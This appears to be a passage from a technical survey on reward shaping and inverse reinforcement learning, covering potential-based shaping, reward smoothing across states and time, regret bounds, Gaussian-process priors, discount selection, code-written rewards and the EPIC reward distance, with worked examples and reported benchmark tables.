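To preserve the best policy, the potential must be zero wherever a run ends. In the corridor, the parked robot gradually gives back the potential it collected. If the run stops after n steps, the robot keeps an extra γⁿΦ(sₙ), which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies as the term that can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped reward is 900 for the first exit and 109 for the second, so the best policy changes to taking the first exit.

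Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential learned by a network won't be zero at the end of a run unless it is forced to be. This also applies to AIRL, where the correction γh(s′) − h(s) has the same form as shaping and h is a network. Anyone who trains a new agent on the full reward f, rather than on g alone, should check the value of h at the end of runs.

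Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a potential difference or multiplying by a positive number may alter the best policy. As Bahrpeyma explains, no other form of change is safe in every environment, but such a change need not do harm. For example, a small penalty for entering the storeroom is not a potential difference, but it doesn't change the best route for a robot driving from cell 0 to the dock. The same penalty could change the best route in a building where the storeroom is a shortcut.

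Keeping the best policy also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for simple learners that store one value per state and action, shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the value table at Φ, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing values within a state. The potential therefore serves as the agent's first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if it is bad. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates, and that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective even though the differences in potential between states stay the same.

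A more basic limitation for IRL is that the theorem covers a term added to the true reward, whereas a learned reward replaces the true reward. The guarantee carries over only if the two rewards differ by a potential term, perhaps after rescaling. AIRL's recovery result shows something like this for deterministic environments with state-only rewards. In other cases, the user has no general reason to expect the two rewards to be related in this way.

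If a user has a crude but correct signal, such as a sensor that detects docking, it is safer to keep that signal as the reward and use a value function computed from the learned reward as the potential, set to zero where runs end. An error in the learned reward may then make the agent waste time, but it does not change which policy is best.

### Blurring across states

Averaging a reward over neighbouring states does not guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. Suppose an agent chooses once where to stop among five positions worth 0, 0, 6, 10 and −20. During the demonstrations, a barrier blocked position 5, and the expert always stopped at position 4.

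Suppose we blur the true values by giving each position half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, repeating the end value where a neighbour is missing. Position 4 then gets 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 1.5. For comparison, we could draw a straight ramp through the first four positions and extend it to the fifth.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Largest jump | Best stop | Regret with 5 open |
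|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | −20 | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Blur | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −12.5 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Ramp | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 30 |

The blur's correlation with the true reward over all five positions is 0.93, but its best stop is position 3, where the agent gets 4 less true reward than at the best position. The best position is next to the worst, and averaging mixes their rewards. In general, this kind of blur changes a position's value by at most a quarter of the sum of the jumps on either side. The change at position 4 reaches that limit, (4 + 30)/4 = 8.5. Blurring therefore does the most damage next to sharp jumps, which is where people want to smooth a reward to make it easier to learn.

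When the barrier comes down, an agent trained on the ramp stops at position 5 and loses 30, even though the ramp looks better than the blur by every measure available during the demonstrations. On positions 1 to 4, the ramp's correlation with the true reward is 0.95, compared with 0.40 for the blur. The ramp is also the smoothest of the three rewards, and its value is highest at position 4, which the expert also treats as the best of the four.

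Demonstrations can show that the blurred reward is wrong, because an expert following it would have had no reason to choose position 4 when they could have stopped at position 3. A few demonstrations are enough, even if the expert sometimes makes mistakes. In the maximum entropy model, the expert would choose position 4 about 98% of the time under the true reward but less than 2% of the time under the blurred one.

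No number of demonstrations can show that the ramp is wrong at position 5, because the expert never had that choice. In the same model, the ramp predicts position 4 about 95% of the time, and enough data on the expert's rare mistakes could show that its values for the other positions are slightly off. Correcting those values wouldn't help, because a reward of 0, 0, 6, 10 and 12 matches the true reward at every open position and still has a regret of 30. More demonstrations behind the same barrier would only make the user more confident in that reward.

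An experiment with smoothing across states gave mostly small effects and some large failures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes*, studied tasks in which an agent picks both a type of action and its settings, such as a kick and its power. Their algorithm, FLEXplore, learns a model of the environment and of its reward, and plans with both. To smooth the reward model, they add the penalty

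(R̂(s,a) − R̂(s̃,a))²,

where s̃ is a slightly altered version of s, chosen to make the difference large. They apply it around high rewards only. In one task, the agent has to catch a target, and a near miss doesn't earn the reward for a catch. Smoothing raises the predicted reward for near misses, which should encourage the agent to explore around the catch.

Wang and colleagues compared training without smoothing, with the smoothing penalty from the start, and with the penalty switched on after 10,000 training steps. The table gives the final scores over four runs, with their spread.

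| Task | Late smoothing | No smoothing | Smoothing from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |
| Goal | 32.21 ± 3.07 | 30.07 ± 4.11 | 28.23 ± 4.83 |
| Catch point | 8.49 ± 2.13 | 8.12 ± 2.32 | −10.29 ± 5.17 |
| Hard move (4) | 6.13 ± 2.27 | 5.61 ± 2.31 | −12.87 ± 6.09 |
| Hard move (6) | 6.97 ± 3.39 | 6.87 ± 4.89 | −34.91 ± 14.89 |
| Hard move (8) | 6.22 ± 6.10 | 6.43 ± 8.22 | −36.28 ± 13.06 |

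Wang and colleagues conclude that late smoothing helps in most tasks but hurts in the hardest, Hard move (8), perhaps because many rewards there are negative and smoothing spreads those too. But the difference in that task is only 0.21, with spreads of 6 and 8, so it is weak evidence of harm. The gains in the other tasks are also mostly small compared with the spread.

The damage from smoothing too early is much clearer. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which is still inaccurate at that stage. The penalty can't correct the model, since a constant reward satisfies it perfectly. It is only useful once the model has learned from actual rewards where the high values are. IRL has no actual rewards, so the model has to learn this from the demonstrations, and away from them nothing opposes the penalty.

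### Smoothing over time

Moving reward from one moment to another is safer if every possible run keeps the same return. Every policy then has the same return as before, so the best policies are unchanged. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves this even for agents that see only part of the state. The condition is strict because it has to hold for failed runs as well as successful ones.

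*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) applies smoothing to agents that learn a model of the environment's reward and train on its predictions. Such models often fail to predict rare rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 at one step and 0 elsewhere. A model that predicts the reward one step late makes two errors of size 1, while a model that always predicts 0 makes only one. If the exact moment of the reward is hard to see in the agent's camera images, always predicting 0 is likely to give a smaller error than trying to predict the reward.

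Their remedy is to replace each reward, before fitting the model, with a weighted average over nearby steps:

r̃ₜ = Σᵢ γⁱ fᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, with Σᵢ fᵢ = 1.

A reward at step u contributes γᵘfᵢrᵤ to the return through each weight fᵢ. These contributions add up to γᵘrᵤ, so the return is unchanged. Their code leaves out the factor γⁱ, which is mostly harmless because the omission multiplies every reward's contribution by the same constant.

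Smoothing can change the total reward near the ends of a run, because the code fills in missing steps by repeating the first or last reward. With the nine-step uniform average used in the experiments, a reward on the last step counts 15/9, or about 1.67 times, while one on the step before counts only 6/9. A final reward of 0.7 would outweigh a reward of 1 in the middle of the run. Averaging over only past rewards undercounts rewards at the end instead. In one version, the agent gets 70% of a reward immediately and the rest over the following steps, so if success ends the run, it never gets the other 30%. Lee and colleagues' proof that smoothing preserves the total doesn't account for these cases. They matter little in long runs with many rewards, but a good deal in tasks like the corridor, where the only reward comes at the end.

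Whether the average uses past or future rewards also matters. If it uses only past rewards, the smoothed reward depends on what the agent has already done. Lee and colleagues prove that this smoothing is potential shaping for an agent that remembers its history. The potential is minus the reward the agent has earned but not yet received, and it must be zero when the run ends.

An average that includes future rewards depends on what the agent will do next, and so on its policy. A model given only the past and present can at best learn what usually follows. Suppose half of the corridor's docking reward is moved one step earlier. The robot then receives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for entering cell 3 and 0.5 for docking, and driving straight still has a return of 0.729. If every run in the data docks, the model learns a reward of 0.45 for a step that ends in cell 3. If that model is then frozen and used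 to train a new robot, the robot can stay in cell 3 and collect 0.45 a step forever, for a return of about 3.6, without docking. The smoothing preserved the return of every run in the data, but the model gives the reward for ending a step in cell 3 whether or not the robot then docks.

In DreamSmooth the reward model keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, so unlike a frozen reward, it can correct such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' learned reward would carry the same risk if, as they suggest, it gives reward for behaviour that usually precedes high reward, but new comparisons could correct the reward during training.

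### Better detection and worse agents

DreamSmooth's results fit this account. On three tasks with large, rare rewards (a robot arm completing tasks at a desk, a robot hand turning a block, and a wheel loader dumping rocks into a truck), averaging rewards over past and future steps greatly improved the agents' performance. Making the reward model larger had almost no effect, and showing it more examples of the rare rewards helped less than smoothing. On standard benchmarks where rewards are easy to predict, smoothing made little difference.

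The exception was Crafter, a survival game that gives a reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements the first time the player reaches it. Smoothing helped the model detect rewards for 15 of the 19 achievements that agents reached, but agents trained with the two-sided averages did worse than agents trained without smoothing. Lee and colleagues suspected false positives, predictions of reward where there was none. To test this, they averaged rewards over the past four steps, the next four, or both. Agents did best with the past-only average and worst with the future-only one, and the averages that included future steps also produced more false positives. This is good evidence that predicting rewards too early made the agents worse, at least in this game.

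*DexWAC* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robot hands, tests two models on 400 runs, 266 of them successful. One model was fitted to smoothed rewards and the other to plain success labels. The model fitted to smoothed rewards detects more of the successes on all eight tasks. This is promising, but a detection rate counts only the real successes that a model recognises, so a model that predicts success everywhere gets a perfect score. The comparison leaves out false positives and the performance of agents, and the two models also differ in other training settings. Given the Crafter results, a higher detection rate is not enough to show that a reward is safe to train on.

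Smoothing over time also can't help an agent that never succeeds, because spreading zeros over neighbouring steps gives zeros. *SLOPE* (2026) reports no significant gain on simulated robot-arm tasks with rare rewards from DreamSmooth's method, which spreads a reward over a few steps to make it easier to predict. SLOPE's own method builds a potential that can also guide the agent to the reward from far away, and it learned faster and reached higher success rates.

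### How much a reward error can cost

So far, whether smoothing did harm has depended on the details of the task, but a more general guarantee requires only the size of the largest error. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses this guarantee to argue that training language models on a reward recovered from demonstrations is safe. The guarantee holds for any task with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting.

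Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and ε the largest difference between them in any state and action. Let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s during a run. A policy's return is then the sum of ρ(s,a)r(s,a). If training changes the policy's visits from ρ to ρ′, the true gain is

Σ(ρ′ − ρ)r = Σ(ρ′ − ρ)r̂ + Σ(ρ′ − ρ)(r − r̂).

The first sum on the right is the *proxy gain*, the improvement measured by the learned reward. In the other sum, no error is larger than ε. Each policy makes H visits in total, so the visits can differ by at most 2H, which happens when the two policies have no state and action in common. Therefore

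true gain ≥ proxy gain − 2Hε.

Applying this to the best policies under the two rewards limits the regret. Moving from the policy that is best under the true reward to the one that is best under the learned reward can't lower the learned return, so the proxy gain is at least 0 and the regret is at most 2Hε. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With 500 steps and a largest error of 0.1, the deduction is 2 × 500 × 0.1 = 100. If the true reward is between 0 and 1 per step, that is a fifth of the highest possible return, and an agent whose learned return rises by 80 may have become worse under the true reward. The full deduction applies only in the extreme case where the learned reward overestimates every step of the new policy and underestimates every step of the old one, each by 0.1. If the policies share 90% of their visits, the deduction falls to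 10. Small changes to a policy that already works are therefore much safer than training a new agent whose visits may overlap little with the old policy's.

Finding ε is harder than applying the formula. Fitting can give the average error on the data, but the guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere either policy goes. In the stopping example, the reward of 0, 0, 6, 10 and 12 has no error at any position the expert could reach and an error of 32 at position 5. Once the barrier is gone, the guaranteed regret for a single choice is at most 64, and the actual regret is 30. A user who computed ε from only the open positions would have concluded the regret was 0.

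In other cases, the largest error makes a reward look more dangerous than it is. The shaped corridor reward differs from the true reward by 0.75 on the final move, so with γ = 0.9 the guarantee only limits regret to 15, although no policy can earn more than 0.729 from the start. The actual regret is 0, and it would still be 0 if the potential were multiplied by 100, which would raise the limit to 1,500.

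The guarantee goes wrong here because it treats each step's error as if it could add to the others, whereas errors made of shaping cancel along a run. The remedy is to remove them before measuring. Adding a potential term to r̂ doesn't affect the proxy gain, since it shifts the return of the old policy and the new one equally, as long as both start in the same states and the potential is zero at the end. The guarantee therefore holds for every choice of potential, and the user can take the one that gives the smallest deduction:

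true gain ≥ proxy gain − 2H × min over Φ of max |r(s,a,s′) − r̂(s,a,s′) − (Φ(s′) − Φ(s))|.

If a learned reward differs from the true reward only by shaping, the deduction is now 0. Reward distances that ignore shaping use the same idea. The deduction for the ramp in the stopping example does not shrink, because every run there is a single choice from the same starting point. A potential that is zero at the end therefore shifts all five values equally and leaves position 5 ahead of position 4.

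## Choices in fitting that decide how smooth the reward comes out

Every fitting procedure must assign rewards to states the expert never visited. In the stopping example, extending a straight line gave position 5 a reward of 12, although its true reward was −20. Several choices determine how a method assigns these rewards, and a practitioner makes most of these choices before seeing any results. Some, like the gradient penalty, are meant to change smoothness, while others, like the discount, change it as a side effect.

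### A prior over reward functions

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used one as a prior for the reward and combined it with the maximum entropy model of the expert. The prior's assumptions about smoothness are in its *kernel*, which gives the covariance between the rewards at two inputs:

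k(x,x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ Λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Here x lists the features of a state, β is the prior variance of the reward, and Λᵢ is the weight on feature i. The *length scale* of a feature is 1/√Λᵢ, roughly the distance over which the reward can change much. The rewards of two states one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales.

The method fits the weights, β and the rewards u at a set of *inducing points*, looking for values that make the demonstrations likely and also suit the prior. For any other state,

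mean = kᵀK⁻¹u and variance = β − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where K holds the covariances among the inducing points and k those between the points and the new state. With a single inducing point at distance d and one length scale ℓ, the mean is u exp(−d²/2ℓ²) and the variance is β(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). Far from the point, the mean returns to the prior mean of zero and the variance climbs back to β. The steepest slope of the mean is 0.61u/ℓ, so doubling the length scale halves it.

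The estimate is therefore flat far from the data, whatever the true reward does there. The variance distinguishes this flatness from a flat stretch that the data support. Suppose we know the rewards at positions 1 to 4 of the stopping example exactly, the length scale is one position, and the prior standard deviation is 10. The estimate is then 10 at position 4, with a standard deviation of 0, and 5.7 at position 5, with a standard deviation of 7.1. An agent that maximises the mean stops at position 4, as it should.

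This is partly luck. Subtracting 15 from every known reward doesn't change which choice is best, but it changes the estimate for position 5 to −2.2. Position 4 now has −5, so the agent stops at position 5 and loses 30. A prior mean of zero makes unknown places look poor when the known rewards are positive, and attractive when they are negative. The standard deviation is 7.1 in both cases, and an agent that maximises the mean minus one standard deviation stops at position 4 both times. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues for estimating uncertainty about a reward mainly because it shows which areas lack demonstrations and can guide the collection of more.

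The method published by Levine and colleagues doesn't report this variance, though. It sets the variance given the inducing points to zero to keep the fit tractable, and it uses only the mean in new environments. Computing the variance afterwards can also give a misleading answer. Levine and colleagues recommend inducing points that cover the reward function well, and in practice they used the visited states plus some random ones. The formula above gives zero variance at every inducing point, including random states the expert never went near. It leaves out the term kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k, where S is the uncertainty about u that remains after the demonstrations are taken into account. Adding this term brings the variance back to about β at points where the demonstrations give no information about the reward.

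Even the corrected variance depends on the length scales. The fit penalises large feature weights, so the weight of a feature that barely varied in the demonstrations tends to shrink towards zero. A weight near zero means a very large length scale, so the reward is flat along that feature and the variance stays low. If every driving demonstration took place on dry roads, the variance could be as low on icy roads as on dry ones.

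A smooth kernel is also a poor match for a true reward with jumps. In one of Levine and colleagues' tests, coloured objects lie on a 32×32 grid. The true reward is positive within three cells of one colour and two of another, negative near the first colour but not the second, and zero elsewhere. When the features were continuous distances, they switched to a kernel that stretches part of each feature's range, so that the reward can change quickly there and stay flat elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps, the learned rewards produced policies as good as those from the true reward. Sixteen such demonstrations reach at most about an eighth of the cells, but they can be enough because the reward depends on distances to objects. Coverage therefore has to be measured in features rather than cells.

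The prior can even determine the whole answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) describes a version that picks the most probable reward among those that make the expert optimal. If the prior mean is zero, this version picks the zero reward, which makes any expert optimal and is the most probable. The maximum entropy model rules this out, because under a zero reward the expert would act at random.

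### The planning horizon

Most IRL methods repeatedly compute the best policy for a candidate reward, which requires a discount factor. With a discount factor near 1, a single reward at the dock explains why the corridor robot drives right from the first cell. With a discount factor of 0, only the reward for the next step counts, so the reward has to favour moving right in every cell. A lower discount factor therefore tends to produce a reward that is smoother in time but reflects the expert's actions more than the expert's goal.

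Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a discount γ below the true one, γ₀, can give better policies when demonstrations are scarce. They bound the loss in true value, with probability 1 − δ, by

2R_max/(1−γ)² × √(ln(|S||Π_γ|/δ)/2N) + R_max(γ₀−γ)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ)).

N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, |S| the number of states, R_max the largest reward, and |Π_γ| the number of policies that can be optimal at discount γ. The first term covers errors in the reward, which grow with γ because more policies can be optimal over a longer horizon, making overfitting easier. The second covers the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which shrinks as γ approaches γ₀. The sum should be lowest at an intermediate value of γ.

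The bound is too loose for choosing a discount. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R_max, and at γ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90R_max. The count of policies is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues put it at one for a discount of 0 and show that it grows with the discount. But any policy is optimal at every discount if the reward is 1 for its actions and 0 for all others. The count therefore grows only if something restricts the reward, for instance if the action with the highest immediate reward is fixed in advance, which IRL normally leaves open. Overfitting remains a plausible explanation, but the proof doesn't establish it.

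The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used two gridworlds, of 100 and 225 cells, with rewards at a few goals, and two worlds with denser rewards that depend on nearby objects. The true discount was 0.99. In ten random environments per task, they drew 20 candidate discounts, fitted a reward with each on 80% of the data, and kept the discount whose policy made the fewest wrong choices on the other 20%. Two IRL algorithms, one of them maximum entropy, made fewer errors with a discount below 0.99 at every amount of data tested. The best discount was high when data were very scarce, lower with a moderate amount, and higher again with more. The discount chosen by cross-validation did almost as well as one chosen using the expert's action in every state.

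All 20 candidates were below 0.99, so the search could not have selected a longer horizon. The score also counts the states where the policy differs from the expert, and that count can be a poor guide to regret, as it was for the corridor robot that turned back one cell from the dock.

A more practical problem arises when someone freezes the reward and then trains with a different discount. Xu and colleagues evaluate each reward with the discount it was fitted with, but a new user may not, and potential shaping is harmless only at the discount it was built for. For example, shaping the corridor's true reward at a discount of 0.9, with a potential of minus a quarter of the distance to the dock, gives the robot 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 for each step it stays in the first cell. At a discount of 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 and driving to the dock is worth 1.73, so the robot drives. At 0.99, staying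 is worth 10 and driving about 2.1, so the robot never moves.

### Keeping the fit stable

Adversarial methods such as AIRL update the reward against an agent that is itself changing, so the reward they return can depend on when training stopped. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, aim for steadier progress. Their theoretical procedure, TRRO, alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward and choosing a new reward that maximises

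(expert's return − current policy's return) − Cε,

where ε is the largest change in the reward at any state and action. They prove that the likelihood of the demonstrations then never falls, provided that the policy optimisation is exact, the number of actions is finite and the reward is bounded.

The constant C makes this guarantee nearly useless. Changing the reward by at most ε can raise the expert's return by at most ε/(1−γ) and lower the current policy's by the same amount, for a total gain of at most 2ε/(1−γ). But the penalty for that change is Cε, and C is always larger than 2/(1−γ). With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the gain is at most 20ε and the penalty is about 281,000ε. The best step is therefore to leave the reward unchanged, which is why the likelihood never falls.

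Chen and colleagues say only that C is often too large, which makes the updates too small. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a coefficient that rises when the reward is changing too fast and falls when it is changing too slowly. PIRO measures this change on a sample of states from the expert and the current agent. The guarantee no longer applies with these changes.

PIRO still performs well. With one expert run per task, its agents scored slightly above the expert on four of five simulated bodies, for example 5,967 against 5,926 on the four-legged ant. They did less well on harder tasks, scoring 9.4 against the expert's 26.9 in a medium-sized maze. These agents were trained alongside the reward, so their scores support only the claim that the reward reproduces the expert where it was fitted. In a check on a 7×7 grid, the learned reward closely matched the true one, but that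 true reward was minus the distance to the goal, which is already smooth.

Limiting how much a reward changes between updates doesn't limit how much it changes between neighbouring states, so a stable fit can still produce a jagged reward. A rising likelihood also doesn't determine the reward where the expert had no choice, such as at position 5 behind its barrier, so two stable runs from different random seeds can end with very different values there. Ensembles of fitted rewards use this disagreement as evidence of where the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined.

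### Writing the reward as code

The form chosen for the reward also limits its possible shapes. A common restriction is to let it depend only on the state. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts it to a short Python program. A language model reads expert and random trajectories and writes candidate programs. An evolutionary search keeps those that best separate the two, using AIRL's loss as the score, and sends misjudged states back to the model so it can revise the programs.

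On 20 levels of BabyAI, a gridworld with instructions such as "go to the red ball", eight expert trajectories per level were enough for GRACE's reward to reach an accuracy of 1.0, meaning that it always ranked the final states of successful expert runs above the states of an untrained agent. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents with the same algorithm and settings on GRACE's rewards and on the true reward, which arrives only on success. The agents trained on GRACE's rewards had a higher success rate on seven levels, the same on nine and a lower one on four. Their largest advantage was a success rate of 1.00 against 0.39, on a level where the agent has to open a door described by its location.

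GRACE's largest loss was 0.35 against 0.79, on a level where the agent has to open the door that matches a key. Its reward had perfect accuracy there too, but the test was easy. It checks whether the reward ranks an untrained agent's states below the expert's, and an untrained agent rarely opens the wrong door. The true reward also did better on all four simulated robots, where the benchmark's reward already arrives at every step. On the ant, for example, it scored 6,239, against 5,707 or 6,085 for GRACE, depending on the language model. These results fit the idea that GRACE's advantage comes from spreading a rare reward over time.

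Readable code lets a person check the best policy by hand. One BabyAI program from Sapora and colleagues gives a reward of 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1+d), where d is the distance to the target. An agent standing next to the target but facing away gets 0.5 a step. Success ends the run, and the discount is 0.999, so waiting one step before turning is worth 0.5 + 0.999 × 100 = 100.4, more than the 100 for turning at once. The best policy is therefore to wait until time has almost run out. Success rates would reveal this only if the agent waited too long.

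Comments in the code are less reliable than the code itself. In the printed reward for the hopper, a comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the line adds 2 × min(0, x₀), which is a penalty. For x₀ = −0.3 it adds −0.6, and a later line subtracts another 0.15. The program therefore gives higher rewards for values near zero. GRACE's hopper agents still scored 2,143, compared with 2,212 with the true reward, so a good score doesn't show that the comments explain the reward correctly.

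The same program adds 3 to the reward for each unit of feature 5, with no upper limit. A reader can see how steep the reward is and how it extrapolates, but not how far the data extended, because the code gives no variance. Someone who knows the task can also notice what the reward leaves out. On a level with two doors, GRACE often generated rewards that ignored the order in which the doors were opened, and on another level it sometimes ignored where the agent dropped the objects. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice the error first.

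### What to record at fitting time

Much of this information is cheap to save during fitting and hard to reconstruct from a frozen reward.

| Record | What to save | Why a later test needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The features of every demonstrated state and action, the starting points, and any barrier that limited the expert's choices | To tell whether a test state is close to the data |
| Regularisation | Penalty weights, length scales, prior mean and variance, and extra fits at half and double the strength | To tell whether the data or the settings made the reward smooth |
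| Seeds | Every fit, including rejected ones, with its seed, stopping point and likelihood | To tell a property of the method from one lucky run |
| Held-out demonstrations | Whole runs that played no part in fitting or in choosing settings | To measure fit on behaviour the reward could not have memorised |
| Training conditions | The discount, the rule for ending runs and any rescaling | To train new agents under the conditions the reward assumes |

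Refitting the reward with different penalties is worth the extra computing time. If halving the penalty leaves the reward unchanged near the demonstrations but changes it away from them, the penalty was making it smooth in those outer regions.

Once a practitioner has used a validation set to choose the discount, as Xu and colleagues did, the error on that set is no longer a fair estimate of the error on new data, so a third set has to stay untouched. Splitting by individual steps can put the same state in both the training and the test data, and a reward that has memorised the expert's actions will then pass the test. Holding out whole runs reduces this problem, and holding out runs from new starting points reduces it further.

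## Measuring the learned reward against a known one

An experimenter who has a benchmark's true reward can compare it with the learned one directly, without training an agent. When an agent trained on a learned reward does badly, the fault may lie with the reward or with the learning algorithm. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the worst of the three.

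### Correlating the returns

The simplest comparison is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one set of numbers rises in a straight line with the other, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when it falls in a straight line. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, report a correlation of 0.99 between their learned reward and the true one on the hopper. Their method fits a single network Q to the demonstrations and reads the reward off it:

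r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, including a bonus for randomising.

The 0.99 is a correlation between the total learned and true rewards of whole runs. It shows that the learned reward puts runs in nearly the right order, but not that it rewards the right steps within a run. The order can also be easy to get right on the hopper, because scores there tend to follow run length. Where the two are almost proportional, a constant positive reward would also have a correlation near 1. In cart-pole, where Garg and colleagues also report 0.99, the true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, so a constant positive reward would have a correlation of exactly 1. Half-cheetah runs all have the same length, so a constant reward could not produce a high correlation there, and the learned reward's correlation is 0.86. In the video game Pong it is 0.67.

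Another reason for caution is that the classifier reward from generative adversarial imitation learning has a correlation of 0.90 with the true reward on the hopper. If training goes ideally, that classifier ends up useless as a reward, so a correlation of 0.90 is not strong evidence that a learned reward is useful.

A correlation between the learned and true rewards on one policy's runs is also weak evidence of how well they correlate on another's. Garg and colleagues used 10 expert demonstrations, but they don't specify whether the runs they compared came from the expert, the trained agent or something weaker. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from this problem. It defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy, and counts the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy.

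Finally, the correlation between returns can be misleading, even for equivalent rewards, because the −Φ(s₀) that shaping adds to a run's return varies with the starting state. If runs start in two places and both rewards include a potential of 1,000 at one of them, that term dominates the returns and the correlation is close to 1, however different the rewards are otherwise. If only one reward includes it, the correlation can be close to 0 even when the rewards have the same best policies. Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with a shaped copy of itself in a task where an agent moves along a line towards the origin, and the correlation of returns was only about 0.37.

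### Removing the harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance between rewards called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It works on single transitions, meaning a state s, an action a and the next state s′. To remove shaping, replace each reward with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward of every move out of s, so it subtracts Φ(s) from the average of those moves too, and taking that average away cancels it. The average over moves out of s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes what is left.

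To remove scale, take the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and turn it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A small example has three rooms, A, B and C. At each step the robot can go to any room or stay where it is, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The true reward depends on the room where the step ends. The "early" learned reward depends on the room where the step starts, and the "swapped" learned reward reverses the user's second and third choices.

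| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by the room where the step ends | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Early, by the room where the step starts | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Swapped, by the room where the step ends | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the nine possible moves have equal weight, the plain correlation between the true and early rewards is 0, because the true reward depends only on where a move ends and the early reward only on where it starts. For the true reward, moves out of any room average 1, so the correction is 0.5 × 1 − 1 − 0.5 × 1 = −1, and the corrected rewards for ending in A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. For the early reward, moves out of A, B and C average 2, 0 and −2, and the overall average is 0. Subtracting the starting room's average cancels the reward itself and leaves half the average for the room where the move ends, which is again 1, 0 and −1. The corrected rewards match, so the EPIC distance is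 0. The early reward is the true reward plus shaping, with potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for A, B and C.

The swapped reward becomes 1, −1 and 0. Its correlation with the corrected true reward is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, so the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5. Its best policy is still to go to A and stay, so the regret is zero as long as A is open. The distance is above zero because it also reflects what would happen if A closed.

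Correction turns a constant reward into zero on every transition, which leaves the correlation undefined. The distance is defined for an almost constant reward, but rescaling magnifies the reward's small variations, so the result may depend mostly on noise. If a learned reward may be smooth only because it contains no information about the true reward, it makes sense to check the spread of its corrected values before the distance.

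### How well the distance predicts regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio of how often either reward's best policy makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. In the three rooms, the best policy soon stays in A permanently. Staying in A is one of nine equally weighted moves, so K is 9. The typical size is 1.29, so the swapped reward's regret is at most 186. This bound is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 4. The distance would have to be about 0.001 to guarantee losing less than a tenth of that maximum. In practice, the distance is more useful for ranking rewards than for bounding regret.

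To test how well distance from the true reward ranks learned rewards, Gleave and colleagues fitted rewards in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They measured each distance on transitions from random actions, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. They also trained new agents on each learned reward. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Learned reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | New agent's true return |
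|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
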